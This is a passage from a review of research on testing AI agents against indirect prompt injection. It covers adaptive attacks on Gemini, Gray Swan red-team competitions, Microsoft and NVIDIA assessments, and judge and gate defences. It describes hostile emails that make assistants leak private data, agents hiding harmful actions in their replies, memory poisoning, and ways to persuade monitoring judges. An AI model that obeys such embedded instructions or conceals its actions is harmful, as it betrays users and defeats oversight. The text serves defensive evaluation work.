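Shi and colleagues set their attackers a harder problem. A simulated user first told Gemini something private, such as a passport number. The attacker did not know this information or the conversation, but had to write a single email or calendar entry that would make Gemini send the information out. A search program tried out messages on invented conversations, and the researchers then tested the best one on conversations the program had not used.

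Success under these conditions is more worrying for the accounting firm than success after 250 emails to the same inbox, because an attacker could make all the failed attempts on a private copy of the assistant and send the firm only the finished message. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, at least one of three search methods succeeded on more than 70% of unseen conversations in every setting. Producing a highly successful message cost the attacker less than $10.

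The researchers next added eight defences, one at a time, to Gemini 2.0. They attacked each defended model with two kinds of messages, some prepared against the undefended model and others prepared against the defence itself. The second kind did at least as well as the first in 16 of 24 combinations of defence and search method. In the other eight, the first kind worked better, probably because the defence had made the search program's feedback less informative without making the model much safer. A tester who ran only the adaptive search would have overrated those defences, so a thorough test needs both kinds of attack.

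For Gemini 2.5, Google trained the model on successful attacks paired with the correct response, which was to ignore the hostile text and finish the user's task. It then reran 1,799 test prompts with attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0. Their success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. But when the search programs prepared new messages against Gemini 2.5, many of them worked:

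| Scenario and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, search guided by a critic model | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, search with random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, tree search | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, search guided by a critic model | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, search with random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%, so the training did help. It almost eliminated attacks made of random tokens, but attacks in natural language remained a problem. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's resistance if they had relied on the old attacks.

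The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why the tree search did so much better through the calendar. That can't fully explain the difference between 18% and 94.6%, because the 1,799 prompts also used tools missing from the training data. The 18% is also an average over many old messages, while the 94.6% is the result for the best new message, which is the one an attacker would send.

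A simple written warning not to reveal the user's private information, placed after the outside text, worked surprisingly well. With it, the tree search succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in only 10.8% of calendar tests and against Gemini 2.5 in 6.2%. However, the warning named exactly the harm that the test measured, and it could stop the assistant from sharing information when the user wanted it to. It would also do little to protect a firm against false payments. Nasr and colleagues' results for other prompt-based defences suggest that a stronger search might defeat it too.

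### Why varied attacks can matter more than many

Google's method turns red-team results into training data, so collecting as many successful attacks as possible seems natural. He et al. tested that idea in November 2026. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 AgentDyn tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

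The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using one fixed attack and two adaptive searches that were not used to train either copy. For each copy, they reported the result of the most successful attack. The copy trained on the larger collection failed on 47.5% of the tasks and the other on 27.5%, or 19 tasks and 11 tasks respectively (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

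He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different training method and with Llama-3.1-8B. In reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. In supervised training, it learned to copy the actions it would have taken without the attack. They also added a third collection of attacks from their own attack program, PIPETTE-Red. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the best attack broke.

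| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four rows, but two of those are the Llama rows, which provide little evidence about quantity because the programs collected similar numbers of attacks (1,783 and 1,671). One collection was much larger only on Qwen, where the larger collection produced the weaker agent with one training method and the stronger agent with the other. Even the gap between 19 and 11 isn't conclusive. If the two sets of results were independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The experiment doesn't establish that more attacks make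 an agent worse, but it gives a reason to doubt that a larger collection will make it better, since two-thirds more attacks brought no consistent improvement.

The proposed explanation is that an attack program tends to reuse a trick that works. PISmith and RL-Hammer both try to encourage variety by measuring differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its program could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

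Suppose there are ten ways to mislead the accounting firm's assistant. One tester supplies 5,000 successful emails that use two of them, and another supplies 500 that use eight. If training fixes every weakness it has examples of, an assistant trained on the first set still has eight weaknesses, and one trained on the second has two. A persistent attacker may mislead both, but will have to search longer to find a way to mislead the second. The smaller set is more useful, although it would rank far lower in a report that counted successful attacks.

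To measure this kind of variety, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. A program sorted the descriptions into recurring techniques, and another model judged how well these techniques explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen, the score soon levelled off near 0.2. PIPETTE-Red, which earned an extra reward for successful attacks that its known techniques couldn't explain, reached about 0.6.

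The measure has problems. PISmith's score stagnated or fell as its collection grew, although adding attacks can't remove a technique already present. He et al. suggest that repeated attacks crowded out rarer ones when the program sorted them. They also haven't checked the judging model against human ratings. PIPETTE-Red's attacks did produce the most resistant agent in all four rows, but its collections were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, so its advantage could come partly from quantity. A better test would train agents on equally large collections that differed only in variety.

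Some of the defences with low numbers in the table also reduced the amount of ordinary work the models completed. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks left Llama vulnerable on only six tasks, but cut the share of ordinary work it completed from 40% to 15%. The researchers' full method, PIPETTE, avoids this by combining the varied attacks with training the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. With PIPETTE, both small models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before.

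### How strong was the attacker?

He and colleagues tested the full method on three models with two adaptive searches. The stronger was a genetic search from Nasr and colleagues. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it broke 37 of the 40 tasks before the training and four afterwards. This is good evidence of an improvement, because the search was strong enough to break the untrained model almost every time.

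The results for Llama are much less informative. Of 40 tasks, the search broke seven on the original model, five (12.5%) on a version with Meta-SecAlign, and one on a version trained with PIPETTE. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign with a genetic search. The experiments differed in several ways, but only seven successes against the undefended model suggest that this attacker was weak or that Llama was often unable to carry out the injected instructions.

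He and colleagues generated the attacks with a small language model (four billion parameters) that had no instructions about how PIPETTE works and adapted only to the agent's responses. Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON showed that knowing a defence's design can help an attacker, so PIPETTE has not yet been tested against the sort of attacker that broke the twelve earlier defences. He and colleagues accept that a larger budget might break more tasks. They also trained the agent only once, which they say can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after the training.

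Better feedback can make an attacker stronger even without a larger model. An attack program that learns only whether it succeeded can't distinguish between most failed attempts. Zhu and Yang also gave their program credit for moving the agent part of the way towards the harmful action. This raised the success rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which simulate a workplace chat service, to 77.1%, from 58.3% for the best earlier automatic method. A defence that passed a test using the earlier method could therefore fail against the new one, even if the agent hadn't changed.

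### From the laboratory to a real inbox

Adaptive tests need many runs of the agent, so the task sets are small. Running both of He and colleagues' searches on all 420 of their AgentDojo test cases could take 209,160 runs for each defence. They instead used 40 cases that fixed attacks had already broken on an undefended Qwen model. The resulting percentages describe performance on known weak spots and can't be used to estimate performance on ordinary work. One search broke none of the 40 cases on the PIPETTE version of Llama, but even if the cases had been a random sample, the true success rate of the attack could have been as high as 7%.

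The simulations also make some things easier for the attacker. Shi and colleagues assumed the agent always retrieves the hostile message, and they tested the model without the extra safeguards in Google's products. Their attackers could make unlimited attempts and were not monitored. The search programs He and colleagues used had access to every action the agent took, and Nasr and colleagues gave theirs a detector's rating of how suspicious each attempt was. Someone who sends a hostile email to the accounting firm may see nothing unless the assistant replies.

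If the firm uses a product that anyone can buy, an attacker can get around much of this by practising on another copy. How well that works depends on how closely the copy matches the firm's assistant. In Google's fixed test, messages prepared against Gemini 2.0 lost most of their effect on Gemini 2.5, so an attacker who practised on the wrong version would have done badly. But the same search programs, given access to Gemini 2.5, needed only about 2,000 queries to find a calendar entry that worked on 94.6% of unseen conversations.

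## Public red-team competitions against agents

Public competitions pay people to make AI agents break their rules. They attract hundreds or thousands of attackers, who bring more varied ideas than a single program that searches for attacks and adjust their attacks to the agent's responses. The security company Gray Swan has run several on its website, the Arena, with support from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body.

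Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the results. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that the company uses attacks from the Arena to train two products, an automated attacker and a monitor that blocks harmful behaviour. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the competitions test. However, Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, so they could not easily favour one developer.

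### The challenge of March and April 2025

Nearly 2,000 people took part in Gray Swan and UK AISI's Agent Red Teaming Challenge between 8 March and 6 April 2025, competing for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, each of which gave an agent tools and an explicit policy. A medical assistant, for example, was not allowed to share one patient's records with another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 policy violations. Participants repeatedly got every model to violate its policies, for every behaviour they targeted.

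Participants could use direct or indirect injection, and indirect attacks succeeded far more often:

| Forbidden behaviour | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Adopting a conflicting objective | 7.0% | – |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The gap between indirect and direct attacks appears in every category that had both, so it doesn't come only from the mix of categories. But participants chose what to attack, and the scenarios open to indirect attacks may have been easier. For the accounting firm, an indirect attack (the last column) could be an email from a stranger, and a prohibited action could be sending out a client file. In the prohibited actions category, the indirect rate was almost nine times the direct one.

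Zou and colleagues turned the successful attacks into a test suite, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They applied a stricter judge and kept up to five attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, 4,700 in all. With one attack per behaviour, the models violated their policies on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten, the share approached 100% for most models, and with 100 attacks, most models failed on nearly all behaviours. The attacks also succeeded against two models outside the competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini.

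Ten attempts from this suite are much more likely to succeed than an outsider's first ten emails, because they were selected from 1.8 million attempts. Even so, later models resisted Gray Swan's strongest attacks better. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100, so the model evidently resisted some attacks or goals much better than others.

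### Why the same successes can mean 3.4% or 12.7%

Dividing 62,000 violations by 1.8 million attempts gives a success rate of 3.4%, but Zou and colleagues report 12.7% for direct and indirect attacks combined. They define the rate as successful interactions divided by user sessions, but don't define a session or say how many there were. Both figures could be right if a session could include several attempts. A rate of 12.7% would then imply about 490,000 sessions, averaging nearly four attempts each. The 12.7% is also an average, which could differ from the pooled rate if it gave every model equal weight.

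Zou (2025), one of the organisers, gave a third figure in his talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, putting the rate at one violation in 25 chats, or 4%. He also mentioned 60,000 violations in more than 2 million chats, which would be at most 3%.

Gray Swan's next large competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, has clearer records. Over three weeks in late 2025, 464 people attacked 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, distinguish a chat, in which a participant tries an attack and sees the response, from a submission, in which the participant asks for a score. After removing exact duplicates, they counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission.

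These rates are very close to the two from the earlier challenge, so that challenge's "sessions" may have been similar to submissions, though the match could be a coincidence. Either way, a buyer who compared one vendor's rate per chat with another's rate per submission could misjudge their relative safety by a factor of four.

Dziemian and colleagues use the success rate per chat, which counts participants' rough drafts as failed attacks. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the final results, participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37.

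More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. Across all the models, the correlation between scores on that test and attack success rates was weak and could easily have been due to chance.

### Attacks that hide themselves

In 32 of the Arena's 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply concealed this from the user. Ordinary code checked the action. A language model then scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included concealment, and every score had to be above 7. The organisers checked only the reply in two of the other scenarios and only the action in seven, so some of the 8,648 successes didn't have to pass a test of concealment.

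One scenario resembles the work of the accounting firm's assistant. A user asks the agent to look for urgent emails. A hostile marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to open the inbox and misses the deadline.

Concealment delays discovery because a firm often learns of a failure from the employee using the agent. If the agent's reply mentioned that it had sent a client file to a stranger, the employee could report it within minutes, and the firm could switch the agent off the same day. If the reply is an ordinary summary, the employee doesn't notice the first leak or the ones after it. The weakness then remains until a client complains, someone examines the logs, or a test happens to find it.

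Most agents keep a record of their actions that users can open, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complicated for people to check effectively. A firm could have a program search the mail log every night for client files sent to outside addresses, but it would have to anticipate that harm. Few firms would write a program to look for emails wrongly marked as read.

The concealment rule also makes the published success rates lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives its published success rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed the check on the reply, so its success rate of 0.5% implies harmful actions in about 2% of attempts. An operator who wants to know how often an agent would leak files needs the higher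 figures.

The share of concealed actions gives a rough idea of the delay before detection. Suppose employees notice and report every harmful action that the agent's reply fails to hide. Three independent incidents in a row would then go unnoticed 15% of the time if 53% of harmful actions stay hidden, and 1.3% of the time if 23.7% do. These figures are optimistic, because busy employees overlook clues and a real attacker would reuse the best-concealed text.

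### Why the successes kept coming

Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of successful attempts against the number of attempts for each model and found roughly straight lines. The lines would have flattened if participants had been running out of weaknesses to find. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded about once in 200, and the rate did not fall towards the end, so a tester who planned to stop when it fell would not have reached that point.

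Continued successes don't necessarily reveal new weaknesses. The organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, so a participant could change a few words and score again. For several models, successes became more frequent between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and begun to reuse it, as automated attack programs do.

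In the clearest case of reuse, one participant's 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. They presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own controls, and showed that a model can fail to distinguish the operator's instructions from an outsider's imitation of them. These attacks count as 63 successes, but the developer of a vulnerable model might need to fix only one weakness.

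The number of scenarios broken better indicates how widely a model fails, but it can't show how many separate weaknesses the model has, because one trick may break many scenarios and several tricks may break the same one. Tests in one setting are also a poor substitute for tests in another. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies and ranked them separately for agents that called software tools, wrote code or operated a screen. The top three strategies mostly differed between settings.

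### Attacks taken from strong and weak models

To find out whether an attack on one model would work on others, Dziemian and colleagues chose up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They ran the resulting 2,679 attacks against all 13 models and two additional ones. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
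|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Suppose the accounting firm's assistant runs on Opus 4.5. If the firm tests it with 300 attacks collected from Qwen, the firm should expect none to succeed and might conclude that the true success rate is below 1%. If it tests the same assistant with attacks collected from Opus 4.5, about half or more should succeed.

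The firm would have trouble getting the more useful suite. Gray Swan published its testing software but withheld most of the attacks to prevent misuse. The 95 attacks it published had all worked on Qwen, but none worked on any of the closed commercial models. A firm that used them to test an assistant built on Claude or GPT would therefore almost certainly get a perfect score. Gray Swan offers to run the full benchmark on request and gave the complete data to UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

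Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the most resistant models exploit basic weaknesses in how all these models follow instructions, while the weakest models are vulnerable to simpler attacks that stronger ones have learned to resist. Another possible explanation is that only the most skilled participants could break Opus 4.5, and their attacks were better in general. The results for Opus 4.5 also come from only 44 attacks. Participants could reuse a strategy from one model on another during the competition, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

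The 2025 challenge showed the same one-way pattern, which makes it less likely that these 44 attacks were a fluke. It also showed that models from the same developer, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to share weaknesses. If the accounting firm used one of these models to run its assistant and the other to judge the assistant's actions, the same email might fool both.

Attacks that beat a strong model are still not enough for a complete test. Those that beat Opus 4.5 failed on other models between 19% and 56% of the time, and a firm using a weaker model would also need to test the simple tricks that Opus resists. The best single source of attacks is a recent search for attacks on the same model doing the same job.

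### Later rounds and the bounty on production agents

Gray Swan planned to repeat the Arena with new scenarios and current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the open-model developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan's *Latest News* includes an article on the results of the 2025 round but none on the later rounds.

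More recent figures come from a related benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI. According to TechFeed, it contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced the ART benchmark, which Claude models had nearly saturated. So a suite that almost every model failed in 2025 had become too easy for some of them by the summer of 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results:

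| Model | Attacker succeeds in 1 attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The best model from another developer, Meta's Muse Spark, failed within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. These results suggest that the strongest models have improved considerably, but Anthropic helped build the test and published the comparison. Gray Swan also gives each developer the competition attacks that beat its models. If Anthropic used such attacks in training, Opus 5 may do better on this benchmark than against unfamiliar attacks.

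Most of these numbers come from testing models without the protections they would have in a product. For the 2025 Arena, the organisers asked vendors to switch off filters and similar safeguards. By contrast, participants in the email contest analysed by Abdelnabi and colleagues attacked specific defences from December 2024 to February 2025 (Microsoft, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2025).

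A newer competition could show how complete agents perform. Reflection, a co-sponsor, describes a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injection against "production agent harnesses", the software that runs agents in real use. The company calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. The bounty was still open when Reflection published its report, and Gray Swan's news page has no results from it.

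### How the rates relate to real attacks

Attacking an agent was easier in the Arena than it would be at the accounting firm. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, knew the exact action they had to cause, and saw how the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks.

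The rates may not be a true upper bound, because they average over every participant, including beginners and people trying out ideas. A small number of skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, and a better attacker can exceed the average under the same conditions. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 on a replica of the Arena, where humans had succeeded in only a small share.

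The rates also exclude attacks that develop over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, although some that worked in the competition failed when repeated. They disabled extended reasoning on most models, and Kimi K2, the one model they tested both ways, resisted transferred attacks slightly better with reasoning. Participants could choose their targets, so effort was uneven across models. But most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the success rate wasn't clearly related to the number of attackers, so the ranking of models is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

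Reflection avoids some of this confusion by reporting both the share of attempts that succeed against its Beam model and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Its indirect injections seldom worked on any given attempt, but at least one worked in most scenarios.

Willison (2026) describes a public challenge with conditions less favourable to attackers. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal secrets. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had written rules against obeying instructions in emails. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody obtained the secrets. At the 0.5% attack success rate recorded against Opus 4.5 in the Arena, 6,000 attempts would produce about 30 successes.

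Irarrázaval's participants attacked a newer model. They had only one goal, and the rule they had to break named what they were after. In the Arena, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, so an assistant that reveals no secrets in response to 6,000 emails might still be tricked by an email into deleting a file or hiding a deadline.

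## Professional assessments: the assumptions that test cases proved wrong

Participants in Gray Swan's competitions attacked simulated agents. Professional red teams attack agents that organisations really use, and they can also test the plugins, permissions and approval screens around the model. A successful attack usually contradicts something the designers believed. The accounting firm could test its email assistant for six such beliefs, all of which have failed in published work:

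| Belief | Test case that contradicts it |
|---|---|
| Hostile text arrives by one known channel | The hostile text is in a shared document instead of an email |
| The wording of a request reveals that it is forbidden | An email leads to the forbidden action without using any of the expected words |
| Nobody can persuade a model that acts as judge | The hostile text includes reasons for the judge to accept the action |
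| A plain request counts as authorisation | An employee with no right to a client's files asks for one |
| A person who approves an action has understood it | The approval screen describes the action misleadingly |
| The test itself still works | The tester switches the control off and checks that the attack now succeeds |

### What the assessors publish

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced the first edition of its red team's list of failure modes, which was based mostly on interviews and predictions. In June 2026, after attacking deployed agents for a year, the team added seven categories. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the revision. Free agent software had spread faster than security teams could prepare for it. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models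 to tools, had become common, and related software had 99 published vulnerabilities in 2025. Agents that operate a screen had moved from research into use. The team's assessments had also confirmed some of the original predictions and disproved others, though the post doesn't identify which ones were wrong.

NVIDIA's red team published its review on 30 July 2026, after six months of assessments, mostly of agents that people use through a chat service. The agents it could exploit usually had the same four faults:

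- People who had no business with the agent could use it.
- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords and access keys in plain text.

All four are gaps in enforced controls, so a better-trained model would not remove them. Where such controls existed, they helped. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. Tight network restrictions forced the team to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable because the agent sometimes began to refuse. But the team still extracted passwords from some agents through the chat window, which the network restrictions left open.

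Neither company reports how many agents it assessed. Microsoft gives frequencies only in words such as "very high", and the four faults NVIDIA lists describe agents it managed to exploit, leaving out any agents that withstood its attacks. Both companies also choose which findings to publish and have products to promote. NVIDIA's recommended sandboxes include its own, OpenShell, alongside the widely used Docker. One working attack is enough to show that a control can fail, so the assessments are good evidence of that, but they don't reliably show how often such controls fail.

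Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* describes a more open assessment. NVIDIA and the security company Lakera released over 10,000 records of attack and defence runs from a case study of a single agent, NVIDIA's research assistant.

### "Hostile text arrives by one known channel"

Several of Microsoft's new categories describe attacks that arrive by routes other than email, so a firm that scans only incoming email is relying on a false assumption. An agent reads a tool's description to decide when to use the tool, and a plugin's supplier can put hostile instructions in that description without changing any code. An agent that operates a screen can read text too small for a person to notice. In a long session, an attacker can introduce material early on that influences later decisions, although no single step looks suspicious. NVIDIA's *AI Red Team*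 index lists an April 2026 article on hostile text in the instruction files that coding agents read.

Hostile text can also affect an agent after the session in which it arrives. Microsoft's red team often combined indirect injection with memory poisoning, in which the injected text makes the agent save an instruction in its long-term memory. One successful email can then affect many later sessions. A filter on incoming mail would not catch the instruction in those sessions, because it is already in the agent's memory.

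Microsoft advises operators to list every outside component an agent uses, lock its version, and review tool descriptions as carefully as code. That is practical for plugins, but the accounting firm can't review every document in advance. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, passes everything its tools return through the same detector, so a web page gets the same check as a file. The detector can still miss an attack. A check on the agent's actions also covers channels nobody has thought of, since a mail server that blocks client files from going to outsiders does so wherever the instruction came from.

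### "The wording of a request reveals that it is forbidden"

Suppose that in the accounting firm's test of 14 September, an outsider emailed the assistant asking for a client's file and gave a plausible reason, and the assistant sent it. The firm adds a filter that holds outside emails asking for client files. It reruns the test, the filter holds the email, and the firm records the weakness as fixed. A tester then tries three variants of the test. The last column of the table shows what happens if the firm also sets its mail server to block client files addressed to outsiders.

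| Test case | No filter | Filter | Filter and mail-server block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original email | Leak | No leak | No leak |
| Same aim, different wording | Leak | Leak | No leak |
| Original wording, in a shared document | Leak | Leak | No leak |
| A request for the figures instead of the file | Leak | Leak | Leak |

The second row shows that the firm still held its belief about wording after the patch. The third shows that it also still expected attacks to come by email. The tester can tell these two beliefs apart because each variant changes only one feature of the original. The mail-server block stops both variants, but it relies on another assumption, that client data leaves the company as files. To stop the last variant, the firm could remove the assistant's access to client folders while it handles text from outsiders, in line with the proposal David C passed on.

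Anthropic had outsiders check whether a patch worked beyond the attacks that prompted it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier that allows or blocks Claude Code's actions and gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested it with attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The patch therefore also worked on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, which retesting with only the shared set couldn't have shown.

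Ordinary software can depend on wording too. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a program that stands between an agent and a Windows computer. It follows the accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. The agent proposes an action, and a gate with 17 written rules allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. A separate program carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log.

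For a September 2026 preprint, Jing, an independent researcher, wrote 313 test cases and froze them before evaluating any version of the system. In 122 of them, the agent tried to get a forbidden operation past the gate by expressing it differently. Five of these cases used commands that could not have run on any computer, so Jing left them out to avoid crediting the gate with blocking them.

| Version | Disguised operations permitted, out of 117 |
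|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| Full system, with structured requests and stricter approvals | 30.8% |
| Full system in an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The gate that checked text was enforced and deterministic, but it still let through almost half of the disguised operations. One fix was to have the agent submit a structured request naming the operation and the exact file, so that the gate doesn't have to interpret a command. The sandbox made a larger difference because it restricts what a command does, however the agent writes it, but it also stopped six of 54 legitimate tasks.

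The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, five of 66 had an effect, or 7.6%. The close match was a coincidence, because none of the five attacks predicted to work were among the five that did. In one successful attack, the agent deleted a file on a different drive. Jing's model was based on the assumption that a sandbox that prevents writing to a file also prevents deleting it.

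Forbidden goals can also be hard to recognise when an attacker approaches them gradually. Microsoft's red team succeeded with sequences of requests in which no step was clearly abnormal. It recommends monitoring the whole session, which most of the systems it attacked could not do.

### "Nobody can persuade a model that acts as judge"

A model that judges actions can detect requests that a list of forbidden words would miss, but NVIDIA's team regularly got past such judges by making an attack look like routine work. Coding agents install packages and run tests all the time, so a judge tends to approve these commands, even though they can also run an attacker's code.

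A judge may also trust the agent's account of its own work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the stated reasoning in records of 800 web tasks without changing what the agent had done, and found that this alone raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90%. These judges were grading finished tasks, but one that approves actions in advance could make the same mistake if it reads the agent's explanations.

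*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes superficial inputs that made judges accept answers without real reasoning. Blocking the known inputs doesn't solve the problem, because researchers could generate new ones automatically by searching 1.5 million sentences. The problem was worse in larger models, which tended to solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the answer they were given. NVIDIA, however, recommends the newest models as judges because they can be harder to manipulate. Both may be right, since they concern different tasks, so the accounting firm would have to attack its own judge to learn whether a more capable model helped.

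Anthropic instead limits its classifier's input to the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, excluding the agent's explanations and tool results. A hostile web page can still mislead the agent but can't send text directly to the classifier. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of judges for security-testing agents, explains that a judge that reads only the operator's policy and the user's message gives an attacker almost no way to influence it. Tool results would help the judge understand the action but could contain hostile text.

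A classifier that judges an agent's actions can work better with less information. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's explanations and the tool results, it became worse at handling actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. When Anthropic withheld these and also withheld the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

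Tests of the finished product can be weak evidence that its safeguards work. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models failed with the classifier switched on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to block. The attacks also came from a search against an older model, and an attacker who adapted to the classifier might do better.

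### "A plain request counts as authorisation"

The most common failure NVIDIA found was an agent that held one person's credentials but took instructions from anyone on the internal network. When an agent hesitated, team members could often persuade it just by saying they were administrators or were debugging. The agent had no way to check these claims, so it relied on the requester's own word as evidence of permission.

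Jing tested whether a written rule could prevent this. Three models received a system prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of disguised ones. One model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, treated the bare request "please execute this" as sufficient authority. It never refused, and Jing scored it as permitting every dangerous operation.

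That scoring makes the models look worse than they were, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permitting the action, on the assumption that an unattended agent would approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls, so some of the dangerous operations it "permitted" may have been cases where it asked for approval, as the prompt required. The 100% figure applies to an agent that can approve its own requests. An assistant that has to wait for an employee's approval would do better if the employee was paying attention.

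Of the other two models, Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28.0% of its calls about harmless operations and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%. For the three models, the five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, although Jing had set the models to vary as little as possible. If the accounting firm tested such a rule once, repeating the test the next day could easily give a different result.

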